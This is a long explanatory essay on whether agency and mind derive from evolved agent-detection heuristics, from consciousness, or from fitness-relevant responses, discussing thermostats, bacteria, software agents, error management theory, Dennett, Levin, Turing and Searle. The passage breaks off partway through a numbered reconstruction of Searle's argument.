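# Whether agency and mind rest on evolved recognition heuristics or on consciousness

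## What is being asked, and the terms it uses

Agency is the capacity to act. A swimmer exercises it in reaching a beach, unlike driftwood that washes up there. Biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all use the term, but they disagree about what else an agent needs. The widest sense recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* covers anything that changes something else, such as acid acting on metal. Philosophers usually mean something narrower. Since the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the 1950s and 1960s, the standard conception has been that a being is an agent if it can act intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason.

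Agency is usually discussed along with mind and consciousness. Something has a mind if it has mental states, such as beliefs, desires, perceptions or feelings. It is conscious if there is something it is like to be it, as there is for a person with a toothache but presumably not for a stone. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, to distinguish it from being awake or being able to report one's own states. Something may have mental states without being conscious at the time, since a belief can persist through dreamless sleep.

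People quickly recognize agents from little evidence, such as a shape that starts to move by itself or an answer that comes at the right moment. On one view, our ideas of agency and mind grew out of that skill, and philosophers later mistook its rules of thumb for an account of what agents are. On a rival view, only conscious beings can act. On a third, biological view, a system is an agent if its responses affect its own survival or reproduction.

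### A thermostat, a bacterium and a software agent

Computer scientists often say that a thermostat acts when it switches the heating on below a set temperature and off again once the room is warm. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) cites the grades of agent that the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig distinguish. The lowest is the "simple reflex agent", which responds to its present input by a fixed rule, and a thermostat is the stock example. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell think such a system is agent-like only in a loose, metaphorical sense.

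John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", took seriously the question of whether a thermostat has a mind. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". The philosopher John Searle, who found this very funny, recalls in his book *Minds, Brains, and Science* that he asked McCarthy which beliefs his thermostat had (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air*, 2024). McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that the room was too cold, and that the room was fine as it was.

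McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. He also ascribed mental qualities one at a time instead of treating mind as a single concept, so a machine could have a belief without having love, hate or beliefs about its beliefs. His claim that a thermostat has beliefs is therefore much weaker than a claim that it is conscious.

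A bacterium in water with more sugar in one direction swims in short runs, tumbling between them to a new heading. It tumbles less often while the sugar is increasing, so on the whole it drifts towards the sugar. The biologist Stuart Kauffman observed in *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003) that everyone would describe it as going to get food, and so as acting on its own behalf. In *Investigations*, he writes that people say this "without attributing consciousness". On this account the bacterium acts, and nobody has to suppose it is conscious. Whether it has a mind is harder to say, because "going to get food" sounds like a report of a desire, yet the chemistry that explains the swimming contains nothing that looks like one.

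An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools. The label does not settle whether it is an agent in any philosopher's sense. Suppose a programmer reports a bug to such a system, and it reads the code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message when a test fails, and edits again until the tests pass. No person chose the edits, which is a strong reason to say that the system acts. However, as Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI*, an engineer specifies a coding agent's task, and the system can choose only sub-goals and plans. Philosophers who judge ascriptions of belief by how well they predict behaviour (Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance") see no obvious obstacle to saying that the system has beliefs about the code. Those who require the right kind of internal state are far less sure. The cues about consciousness conflict,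 since the system can discuss its work in fluent prose but has no body that could be hungry or hurt.

These verdicts come mostly from scholars, not the general public, and they rank the cases differently for agency and for thought. The bacterium has the best claim to be acting for itself, and the software agent has the best claim to something like thought. The thermostat has a weak claim to either unless one accepts McCarthy's view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action refers to "our wavering intuitions" about which events are active. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien suggests that these intuitions waver partly because people have many ideas about consciousness or freedom before they do any philosophy, but few if any about intentional agency as such. The intentional agents they think about are usually also persons, and people notice the marks of a person instead.

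### Where the concept came from, what an agent is, and how anyone can tell

Someone who asks whether the software agent is "really" an agent may be asking one of several questions. One is where humans got the concept of an agent, which is a matter for psychology and evolutionary biology. Another is what makes something an agent, which is a philosophical question, though science may help with it. A third is how anyone can tell whether a particular thing is an agent, which is a question about evidence.

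How people came to recognize something, what that thing is, and whether a particular case qualifies are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The concept of poison shows the difference. Many toxic plants taste bitter, and people tend to spit out what is bitter, so it is a fair guess that our ancestors first formed the idea of poison through taste. Even if that is right, what makes something a poison is its chemical and physiological effect, which is to damage the body in a fairly small dose. Bitterness is not part of the definition, since carbon monoxide is a tasteless poison and chicory is bitter but safe to eat. Finding out whether a particular mushroom is poisonous requires yet another kind of evidence, such as a field guide or a laboratory test.

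In this example, bitterness is a *cue* to poison, an observable feature from which people infer its presence. Damage to the body is the *criterion*, the condition that settles whether something is a poison, whatever it tastes like. "Spit out what is bitter" is a *heuristic*, a fast rule that goes from cue to verdict and works well on average but sometimes fails. It can fail by a false alarm, as with the chicory, or by a miss, as with the carbon monoxide. For agents, the criterion is in dispute, but the cues include self-started motion and timely replies. A recognition heuristic is a rule that goes from such cues to the verdict "agent".

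Some concepts work differently from "poison". A smell is arguably disgusting only in the sense that it disgusts people, so once we know why it does, no question remains about what being disgusting consists in. Much therefore depends on whether "agent" is more like "poison" or "disgusting".

The philosopher Andrew Sims defends the comparison with poison in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined* (2019). He argues that the concept of an agent grows out of an early and automatic mechanism for detecting agents, and that it refers to whatever sort of thing that mechanism responds to when it works correctly. The mechanism may well be prone to false alarms, but its correct detections are enough to fix what the concept refers to. The sciences would then have to find out what agents are, since philosophers could not settle the question by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's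 *Notes to Agency* contain the reply that the standard theory, which explains action as the effect of beliefs, desires and intentions, need not be a theory of what the word means. It can be an account of one central kind of agency and remain open to correction by evidence.

Nichols (2017), in *The essence of mentalistic agents*, also sees more in the concept than a list of cues. He maintains that people "essentialize" minded agents, which roughly means that they assume an underlying nature behind the visible traits. If he is right, ordinary thinkers already separate cue from criterion, even when they cannot say what the criterion is. (The history of the word is no help with this. Its earliest known use in English, in an alchemical treatise of 1471, was for a force that can act on matter.)

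There may be no single criterion for agency. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, concludes that agency has a nature, but one that is permanently open to dispute, as the nature of art is. He is not persuaded by the arguments that agency resembles Wittgenstein's example of games, which overlap in many ways but share no one feature.

### Kinds of agency

Applying the proposed criteria to the three cases shows how much the criteria differ. Kauffman tentatively defines an autonomous agent as a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle couples a process that releases energy to one that needs energy and then returns to its starting point, as an engine does. Every free-living organism meets this definition, including the bacterium. The thermostat does not, and neither does the software agent, which does not reproduce.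 Kauffman adds that definitions can be useful or useless but not true or false.

Adlam and her co-authors instead require an agent to build a model of its world, use the model to work out the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. Their example is a choice between walking to campus and taking the bus. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance of rain, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth +5. Walking is then worth −5 if it rains and +5 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is (0.8 × −5) + (0.2 × 5) = −3. The agent takes the bus if that scores better than −3. Real agents seldom do this calculation, as Adlam and her co-authors concede, but they do something similar. As far as anyone knows, a bacterium does not compare imagined futures, so it fails this test even though it passes Kauffman's. A software agent that weighs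 two ways of repairing a program comes much closer to making such a comparison, and has at least a fair claim to pass this test, though it fails Kauffman's.

One response is to stop treating agency as a single thing. Sebo (2017), in *Agency and Moral Status*, had already argued from work on animals that we need more than one conception of it. In May 2026 Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, set out three levels at a symposium in Montreal that the AI research consortium IVADO organised. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports them as follows:

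- **Minimal agency** is goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment, and adaptive autonomy.
- **Intentional agency** adds beliefs, desires and intentions, so that the agent represents the world and pursues the outcomes it prefers.
- **Rational agency** adds reflection on those states: the agent can assess itself and revise its beliefs and desires in the light of reasons. Adult humans are the usual example.

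The bacterium easily fits the minimal level. The thermostat interacts with the room and has a goal of a sort, but it is hard to see any adaptive autonomy in a device that always applies the same rule to a temperature somebody else chose. The software agent is harder to classify. It adapts its behaviour to test results, which seems at least minimal, and whether it also has beliefs and desires is the question McCarthy and Searle disputed. Sebo advised asking which capacities matter for the purpose in hand, instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents. He argued that minimal agency may be enough to describe many living things, but that moral status and responsibility have more to do with intentional and rational agency.

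Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher, draw finer distinctions, listing seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place on the reef to settle, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A grain of sand in the same current may follow a similar path to the larva's, but it has none of these capacities.

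Schemes of this kind clear up disputes that are only about words, but other disputes remain. Consciousness does not appear at any of Sebo's levels or among Chai and Railton's seven capacities, and some philosophers will object to that omission.

### The views, and where they part

The *recognition view* holds that humans evolved heuristics for identifying agents from cues, that the concepts of agency and mind grew out of those heuristics, and that philosophers later treated the cues as criteria. Different writers argue for different claims in this account, and a person can accept one without accepting the others.

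The *consciousness view* holds that nothing is an agent unless it is phenomenally conscious, meaning that it has subjective experience. On this view, a system that behaves cleverly but has no experience only appears to be an agent.

On the *fitness view*, agency consists in fitness-relevant responses. An organism's fitness is its expected success in surviving and reproducing, and a response is fitness-relevant if its success or failure affects the survival or reproduction of the system that makes it. The bacterium's swimming clearly qualifies, since a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve.

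The recognition view is mainly about where the concepts came from, while the other two views are about what an agent is. Someone could consistently hold that our concept of an agent began as a way to detect predators and that agents are the systems whose responses matter to their own fitness. The recognition view conflicts with the others only when someone uses it to draw conclusions about what agents are, or about what we are entitled to believe about them.

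The views disagree on four points. One is whether humans evolved to detect agents with a bias towards false alarms. The usual form of the recognition view requires that they did, but the other two views could be true either way.

Another question is whether people tie agency to consciousness at all. If seeing something act leads people to see a conscious mind in it, defenders of the consciousness view can claim to spell out what people already think, and the recognition view offers a rival explanation of why they think it. If people instead accept that a bacterium can act to get its food without being conscious, the consciousness view would revise ordinary thought, and its defenders need an argument for the revision.

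Another question is whether an evolved origin discredits a concept. A debunking argument holds that a belief lacks support because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Such an argument may work against particular sightings of agents, such as faces in clouds, without discrediting the concept of agency, just as the bitterness of harmless chicory does not show that there are no poisons.

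The three views also have different implications for machines. On the fitness view, the software agent is not an agent, however well it programs, as long as passing or failing its tests makes no difference to its own survival or reproduction. On the consciousness view, whether it is an agent depends on whether it has experiences. The recognition view predicts that people will take such a system for an agent because it gives off the right cues, but leaves open whether they will be right.

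## The view that agency and mind began as ways of spotting agents

People could pick out agents long before anyone had a theory of what an agent is. On the recognition view, the theory developed from this ability. The argument for this view has five steps.

1. For our ancestors, failing to notice a predator or a rival usually cost far more than taking fright at nothing. The anthropologist Guthrie (1993), in *Faces in the Clouds*, builds a theory of religion on this asymmetry.
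2. Selection therefore favoured fast detection from a few cues, at the price of some false alarms. The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the hypothesis its usual name, the "hyperactive agent detection device", in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000).
3. Knowing that something is an agent is of little use without a guess at what it will do next, and a handy way to guess is to ascribe goals and beliefs to it. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that life among other clever primates made such guesses valuable. Daniel Dennett described how they work.
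4. People came to apply the same ascriptions to themselves. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story in which this happens with thoughts, and the neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes a similar proposal about awareness.
5. Philosophers then asked what the ascribed property really is, and turned the marks by which people recognized it into a criterion for having it. The biologist Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, comes close to this charge. He writes that a system's origin and composition were good enough heuristics for recognizing agency in past decades, and he objects to making a big vertebrate brain or an evolutionary history a requirement for mind.

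Neither Sellars nor Guthrie argued for the whole sequence, because Sellars was not concerned with predators and Guthrie was trying to explain belief in gods. A person might accept the first four steps as history and still doubt that the fifth describes a mistake, since there is nothing obviously wrong with asking what a property really is.

### When it pays to flee

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass and must either flee or go on feeding. Let p be the probability that a predator made the noise, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, both measured in fitness. Fleeing is a mistake only if there is no predator, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × M. Fleeing is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

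p > F / (F + M).

If fleeing from a harmless noise does 1 unit of harm and failing to flee from a predator does 99, an animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100. It should therefore run even from a noise that is 98 per cent certain to be harmless. Suppose it hears 1,000 rustles, 20 of them made by predators. If it always flees, it has 980 false alarms and suffers 980 units of harm. If it never flees, it makes only 20 mistakes but suffers 1,980 units. Always fleeing leads to 49 times as many mistakes but about half the harm.

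The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and most of its fall happens while that ratio is small. It is 50 per cent when the two errors are equally bad and 25 per cent when a miss is three times as bad. Raising the ratio from 50 to 99 lowers the threshold only from about 2 per cent to 1.

The result depends on the figures, though. If the animal lost a little over 2 units with each needless dash instead of 1, perhaps because food was scarce, it would do better never to flee. Under the original figures, an animal that can tell rustles apart does better than one that always flees or one that never does. Suppose that 200 of the rustles are heavy and 18 of those come from predators, while the 800 light ones include only 2. The chance of a predator is then 9 per cent for a heavy rustle and 0.25 per cent for a light one, so the animal should flee only from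 the heavy ones. It loses 182 units to false alarms and 198 to the two misses, or 380 in all.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, develop this reasoning into a general account of human bias, which psychologists call error management theory. They ask how strong the evidence for something must be before believing it is worthwhile. Their measure is the likelihood ratio. For a long thin object on the path, this is the probability of seeing what one sees if it is a snake, divided by the probability if it is a stick. In their example, sticks outnumber snakes by nine to one, a needless retreat carries a loss of 1, and a missed snake carries a loss of up to 50. At 50, retreating is the better choice even when the evidence is more than five times as likely with a stick as with a snake. Given the nine-to-one odds, this means retreating when the probability of a snake is as low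 as about 2 per cent, which is also what the simpler rule gives for losses of 1 and 50.

Selection need not favour false alarms. Haselton and Nettle find that when snakes are both rare and fairly harmless, the best policy is biased against detecting them. The claim that our ancestors evolved to over-detect agents therefore depends on how common and how dangerous those agents were.

### Betting on agents

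Guthrie applies similar reasoning to perception. What people see and hear is ambiguous, so perceiving something always involves a guess, and he argues that people do best to guess first at the possibility that would matter most if true. A hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear wastes a little effort, but the opposite mistake could kill him. Guthrie compares this strategy to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God's existence because the possible gain is far greater than the possible loss.

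The bet applies to anything that might be alive or humanlike, including predators. Seeing something as alive lets a person stalk it or run from it, and seeing it as humanlike lets them try to establish a relationship with it. Other humans are usually what matters most to humans, so Guthrie expects people to find humanlike things everywhere, including in weather, plagues and traffic accidents. He regards religion as the most systematic result. He thinks animals make the same bet, as when a horse takes blowing paper for a threat. The habit persists even in people who know about it. On the evening a publisher accepted his book, a sideways shower soaked Guthrie's legs, and he was indignant at the unfairness until he saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler.

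This theory is mainly about mistaken sightings of agents, but it also bears on the concept of mind. Guthrie (2016), in *Religion as Anthropomorphism*, suggests that our prototype of an intentional agent is our concept of the human mind. If so, a person who mistakes a noise for an agent is already treating it, to some degree, as something with a mind.

Barrett turned the general strategy into a claim about a specific mental mechanism. His review presents religion as a product of ordinary cognition, and the best-known candidate for the process involved is an over-sensitive agent detector. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, report several strong critiques of this proposal and no supporting evidence.

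### Caution without false belief

McKay and Efferson (2010) object in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that an animal can flee from every rustle without believing each time that a predator is there. They distinguish biased behaviour, in which one kind of mistake outnumbers the other, from biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports under Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence). When one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other, it calls for biased behaviour even if every belief is accurate.

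Their example is the actor George Clooney in a bar. Suppose he approaches any woman he thinks has more than a 1 per cent chance of welcoming him, and 2 per cent of women would. If he knows this figure, he approaches every woman and gets slapped 98 per cent of the time, without having deceived himself. The same numbers apply to the rustling grass, where the animal that always flees could know that 98 rustles in 100 are harmless.

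McKay and Efferson trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. By that definition, someone who buys fire insurance comes close to believing that the house will burn down.

Behaviour alone also reveals very little about its causes. In McKay and Efferson's model, three estimates affect the choice: how likely the dangerous state is, how much worse the more harmful mistake would be, and how likely it is that the mistakes differ in harm at all in this setting. Raising any of them makes caution more likely, and a rise in one can make up for a fall in another. An observer who sees only a jumpy animal therefore cannot tell which estimate is responsible, or whether any of them is wrong.

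McKay and Efferson allow that false beliefs could have evolved if something prevented brains from forming accurate ones. For example, the neural circuitry for Bayesian inference in every domain may require too many resources. Someone who hears an object approaching does best to estimate its arrival time accurately and get ready early. But if they can't estimate it accurately, estimating too early is better than estimating too late.

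Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) reply in *The evolution of error* that such limits are common. To keep its beliefs accurate and be cautious only in its actions, an animal must keep track of probabilities and consequences, which it often cannot do. A bias in belief might have used fewer resources, worked faster, or evolved more easily from existing machinery. It might also have been a local peak, a design that any small change would make worse, so that selection could never reach a better design that required larger changes.

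These reasons are plausible, but they show only what might have happened, and none is specific to agents. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), counted a false belief as an evolved design feature only if it was adaptive in itself and did not reduce to a cautious policy for action, which is a stricter standard. Of the candidates they surveyed, only positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, met it. Efferson, McKay and Fehr, in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (2020), modelled distorted belief and cautious choice as separate processes. In the model, people misread their evidence without knowing it, but their beliefs still tended towards the truth unless the misreading was severe. In the accompanying experiment, a prime meant to trigger hyperactive agency detection had no detectable effect on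 choices.

The recognition view can survive all this because it needs animals to have beliefs about agents but doesn't need those beliefs to be false. But the objection can be taken further than McKay and Efferson take it, because an animal can bolt at rustles without any idea of what made the noise. A reflex from ear to leg would be enough, and it would be faster than first thinking that somebody is there. The consequences of errors may explain why animals are jumpy, but they do not explain why any animal came to have the concept of an agent, which the third step of the argument has to explain.

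### Predicting other minds

Living with rivals and allies who remember, cheat and make up takes more than the kind of reflex that may be enough to escape a leopard. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), Humphrey asked why monkeys and apes show much more intelligence in the laboratory than finding food in the wild seems to require. The gorillas he had watched in Rwanda had food all around them and little to fear. He answered that the difficult part of a primate's surroundings is the other primates. Each member of a group has to work out what the others will do, how they will respond to its own moves, and what it stands to gain or lose, from evidence that is ambiguous and soon out of date. He compared this to chess, in which a player faces an opponent who is also planning.

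This supports the third step better than the case of predators does. A rival's next move depends on what it wants and what it has seen. Suppose one ape watched the keeper hide some fruit and another did not. An observer who thinks the first ape wants the fruit and knows where it is can predict its behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, whichever path it takes and whatever is in the way, while an observer who could only list its past movements would have to start again each time. Humphrey's argument shows why such predictions would have been useful, but not that apes make them by ascribing beliefs, since an ape might rely on learned regularities about who does what.

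Humphrey also thought that people apply their social intelligence where it does not belong, as when they try to bargain with nature through prayer and sacrifice, as if it could be persuaded. He suggested that agriculture may have begun as a lucky misapplication of the same skills, with people treating plants as partners in an exchange. His account is close to Guthrie's account of gods, but it starts from negotiation rather than from the ambiguity of what people see and hear.

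### Turning the ascriptions on oneself

The fourth step is harder to believe. Sellars tried to show in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that people could have applied the idea of a thought to others first and then to themselves. It is more natural to suppose that everyone learns what a thought is from their own case and then extends the idea to others, because people seem to know their own thoughts directly.

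He imagines a community whose language covers only public things, including what people do and say, and has no words for what goes on inside a person. One member, Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. To explain this, he proposes that both their behaviour and their speech result from inner episodes rather like silent speech, which he calls thoughts. Jones first uses the theory to interpret other people, then teaches it to his neighbours, who find that they can apply it to themselves on the same sort of evidence. Dick, for example, notices that he has picked up an umbrella and is frowning at the sky, and concludes that he thinks it will rain. After some training, Dick can use the theory's terms to report his own thoughts directly, saying "I think it will rain" without first looking at what he is doing.

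Sellars called this a myth and used it against the assumption that knowledge of one's own mind is given, prior to any concepts learned from others. It is not evidence of how anyone's ancestors talked. He also thought Jones was right. Chemists proposed molecules to explain the behaviour of gases and other substances, and molecules are real. Likewise, the idea of a thought may have begun as a way to explain other people and still be true of them.

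Graziano extends the approach to awareness. The brain favours some signals over others, a process neuroscientists call attention. According to his attention schema theory, the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, much as it uses a rough model of the arm to move the arm. The model leaves out the neurons and the competition among signals, and depicts attention as something like a ghostly grasp of the thing attended to. When a woman says that she is aware of an apple, she is reporting the contents of this model. She also models whether other people have noticed the apple, and so ascribes awareness to them too. In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) state the general view that consciousness is a construct of the machinery for social thinking, and that people attribute it to others and to themselves.

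If correct, the theory explains why people are convinced that they are aware and why they find awareness so hard to describe in physical terms. Many philosophers would reply that a toothache is not a description of anything, and that explaining why people say they are in pain does not explain the pain. Graziano can answer that such a model would produce exactly this sense that something remains unexplained. Facts about predators or rivals do not settle this disagreement, because it is about what needs to be explained.

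The order of events is also disputed. In *Nature's Psychologists* (1978) and later work, Humphrey argued that introspection evolved because it helps people understand each other. Someone who has been jealous can use that memory to predict what a jealous rival will do. On this account, people know their own minds before they know other minds, the reverse of what happens to Jones and his neighbours. Guthrie doubts explanations that start from self-knowledge, because he thinks people know themselves no more reliably than they know other things. If Humphrey is right, the fourth step has the order backwards, but the weaker claim that the need to predict other people shaped the idea of a mind could still be true.

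### From cue to criterion in Descartes and Turing

According to the fifth step, philosophers turned a cue into a criterion. The obvious place to look for an example is the use of language as a test of thought. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes considers machines built to look and move like people, and offers two ways to tell them from real people. First, a machine might cry out when touched in a certain place, but he could not conceive of one that arranged its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Second, a machine might do some things better than we do, but he thought it would fail at others, because each action would need its own special arrangement of parts, whereas reason serves on every occasion.

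Descartes meant these tests as evidence of a mind, which he took to be a thinking substance distinct from the body. In a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body, and he took animals' lack of speech to show that they had no reason at all. Yet he admitted to More that nobody could prove that animals do not think, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. If he had believed that thought consisted in the ability to speak, animals' lack of speech would have been enough to prove it.

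Alan Turing proposed a conversational test that did not assume a hidden substance behind the conversation. In the imitation game of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed to ask how well machines could play this game instead of whether they could think, a question he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He did not treat passing as necessary for thinking, since he allowed that a machine might do something that deserved to be called thinking but was so unlike human thought that the machine would lose. To the objection that a machine must be conscious to think, he replied that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we rely on a polite convention that everyone thinks.

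Turing had come nearer to the recognition view two years earlier. In his report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he wrote that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing's properties.

James Moor argued in 1976 that Turing's imitation game supplies good inductive evidence of thought but should not serve as a definition of it. Ned Block argued against the definition in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible typed conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say next. It would pass, but it would have no more intelligence than a jukebox. His example is a serious problem for the view that intelligence consists in passing. It weakens the game much less as evidence, because there are too many possible conversations for anyone to build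 the machine.

Neither Descartes nor Turing clearly mistook a test for thought for a definition of it. Descartes used speech to detect thought but had a separate account of what thinking is, while Turing declined to give any such account. The people who took the imitation game for a definition were mostly later readers, some of whom did so in order to attack it. Both tests are also tests for thought, and using them to test for agency would require a further argument, since a bacterium might have agency without language.

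### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett accepts much of the heuristics account but draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks philosophers were wrong to suppose that some further fact must make a successful ascription of belief true.

Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics, as with a rock sliding down a slope. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will do what its maker designed it to do, so the owner of an alarm clock can predict when it will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett's essay "True Believers" on the online forum LessWrong, the predictor works out what the agent ought to want and what it ought to believe, given its situation and what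 it has been in a position to learn. The predictor then expects the agent to pursue those wants in light of those beliefs. If people are talking in a pub while a football match is on television, one credits the football fans with beliefs about the score and the others with beliefs about the conversation. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption as mistakes come to light.

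Dennett rejects the distinction most people would want to draw between things that really have beliefs and things, such as thermostats, that we merely find it convenient to treat that way. For him, having beliefs means being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably. A thermostat is a very poor example because there is so little to predict, but it differs from a person only in degree.

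For Dennett, beliefs are patterns in behavior that exist whether or not anyone notices them. He imagines Martians so intelligent that they can predict everything humans do from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders some shares. If they foresee only this, he argues, they miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns* (1991) he proposed that a pattern is real if someone could use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them item by item. Beliefs are real patterns in that sense. jbkjr reads the Martians as a concession that having intentions is partly relative to the observer, but reaches the same qualified realism, in which the observer affects whether the stance is worth taking but not how well it would work.

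In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), Dennett drew on Barrett's agent detector and explained belief in gods partly by our readiness to take the intentional stance towards anything puzzling. jbkjr extends the intentional stance to the self, suggesting that even the beliefs and desires we experience as our own result from parts of the mind taking the stance towards other parts, or towards the whole.

Two commenters on jbkjr's post raise good objections. Chris Leong imagines a metal ball that seems to act of its own accord because a magnet is controlling it. The stance may predict the ball very well, but the ball is not an agent on its own, so what goes on inside a thing seems to matter too. A defender of Dennett could fairly reply that the pattern belongs to a larger system that includes the magnet and whoever is moving it, but would then be conceding that an observer can find a real pattern and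 attribute it to the wrong thing. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, accepts the stance as an explanation of the human concept of agency. He objects that its success so far does not show that it will keep working in circumstances nobody has observed, and that showing this requires knowing something else, such as how the system works inside.

### Levin's test by prediction and control

Levin argues that experiments should decide which stance to take toward a system. He treats agency as a continuum, and a system's place on it depends on which kind of model lets us predict and control its behaviour most efficiently. He departs from Dennett mainly by adding control. In his view, a scientist should try several ways of changing what a system does, from rebuilding its parts to rewarding it, and see which works best.

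Thermodynamics explains how a thermos flask keeps its contents hot or cold, and no theory of what the flask knows improves on that explanation. Newton's laws are little help in predicting where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go, but a model of its goals helps a great deal. Levin's best example is a pigeon that has to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. An engineer could in principle wire up its neurons one by one, but that is far beyond present technology, whereas a trainer can just reward it for the right answers. Training works because the pigeon can learn, and people trained animals for thousands of years without knowing anything about brains. Levin wants biologists to try the same approach on less likely candidates, including gene networks, some of which show a simple form of associative learning in computer models.

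Levin's argument applies the same reasoning as Haselton and Nettle's to how scientists ascribe minds. Scientists usually refuse to ascribe a mind to anything until they have no choice, because they want to avoid false alarms. Levin points out that misses do harm too. A biologist who wrongly assumes that a tissue cannot learn will never try to train it, and may miss a medical treatment. He even says that there is no such thing as anthropomorphizing, because humans have no unique essence to wrongly ascribe to other things. His own example of a thermos counts against this claim, because someone who insisted that the thermos had preferences would be making a mistake, and "anthropomorphism" seems a good name for it.

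Levin also argues that no sharp line separates real minds from apparent ones. Bioengineers can combine living cells with robotic parts in any proportion, and he asks how many cells a robot would need before it had true preferences. Any particular number looks arbitrary. But this shows less than he claims, since day and night differ even though no particular second separates them. A defender of the consciousness view could accept that some cases are borderline and still deny that a thermostat is one of them.

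Besides the test by prediction and control, Levin also proposes a criterion that all selves share, which is that they spend energy to reach particular states despite obstacles. By this criterion, a thermostat has the simplest kind of goal, which Levin compares to a hydrogen atom, and a bacterium has goals that extend only a very short way in space and time. This looks like a claim about what agents are, and it could conflict with the test. Observers with better instruments might one day predict and control a bacterium more efficiently through its chemistry than through its goals. The bacterium would then have less agency by the test, even though it had not changed.

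Levin proposes widening Turing's game into a set of tools for detecting agency in unfamiliar systems, whatever their material or origin. These tools would replace the recognition heuristic people inherited with one they had designed and could correct. He leaves phenomenal consciousness aside for most of the paper because he thinks it is probably impossible to understand without first understanding cognition. Dennett would not leave it aside, since he thinks a full account of what a system can do, including what it can report about itself, leaves nothing about consciousness unexplained. Neither sees a further fact about whether a system is really an agent once it is known which models best predict and control it. Defenders of the consciousness view think there is a further fact, which concerns whether the system has a subject who acts.

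## The view that agency requires consciousness

People who believe in this further fact disagree about how much of agency depends on it. They defend three claims of increasing strength:

- Only conscious beings can be moral agents, which means acting for moral reasons and being responsible for what one does.
- Only conscious beings can act intentionally.
- Only conscious beings can act at all.

Anyone who thinks that only conscious beings can act must also accept that only conscious beings can act intentionally or be moral agents, since moral agents act intentionally and acting intentionally is a way of acting. A single moral agent without consciousness would therefore refute all three claims. A bacterium that acts without consciousness would refute only the broadest claim, that all action requires consciousness.

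Most defenders of a consciousness requirement are writing about moral agency, as Himma does in *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*. He counts dogs as agents even though they cannot deliberate about reasons, but he does not count trees, because a tree grows leaves without performing an act. Fewer writers explicitly defend the claim that intentional action requires consciousness. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, finds it in a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, and John Searle's theory of mental content leads to much the same conclusion. Helen Steward comes closest to the broadest claim, that all agency requires consciousness.

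All three claims are about which beings can act. They do not require a being to be conscious of everything it does, so a conscious person who scratches an itch without noticing is not a counterexample to any of them.

### Searle's argument from content

Philosophers use the word "intentional" in two ways. People act intentionally when they do something on purpose. An intentional state is one that is about something; the belief that the kettle is on, for example, is about the kettle. The standard theory of action connects the two senses by explaining action in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, which are intentional states. If such states require consciousness, then on this theory so does intentional action.

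Searle gave an argument in 1990 that would support this condition. It relies on what he called aspectual shape. A thirsty man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff, so his desire represents its object under one aspect and not another. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

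1. Every intentional state has an aspectual shape.
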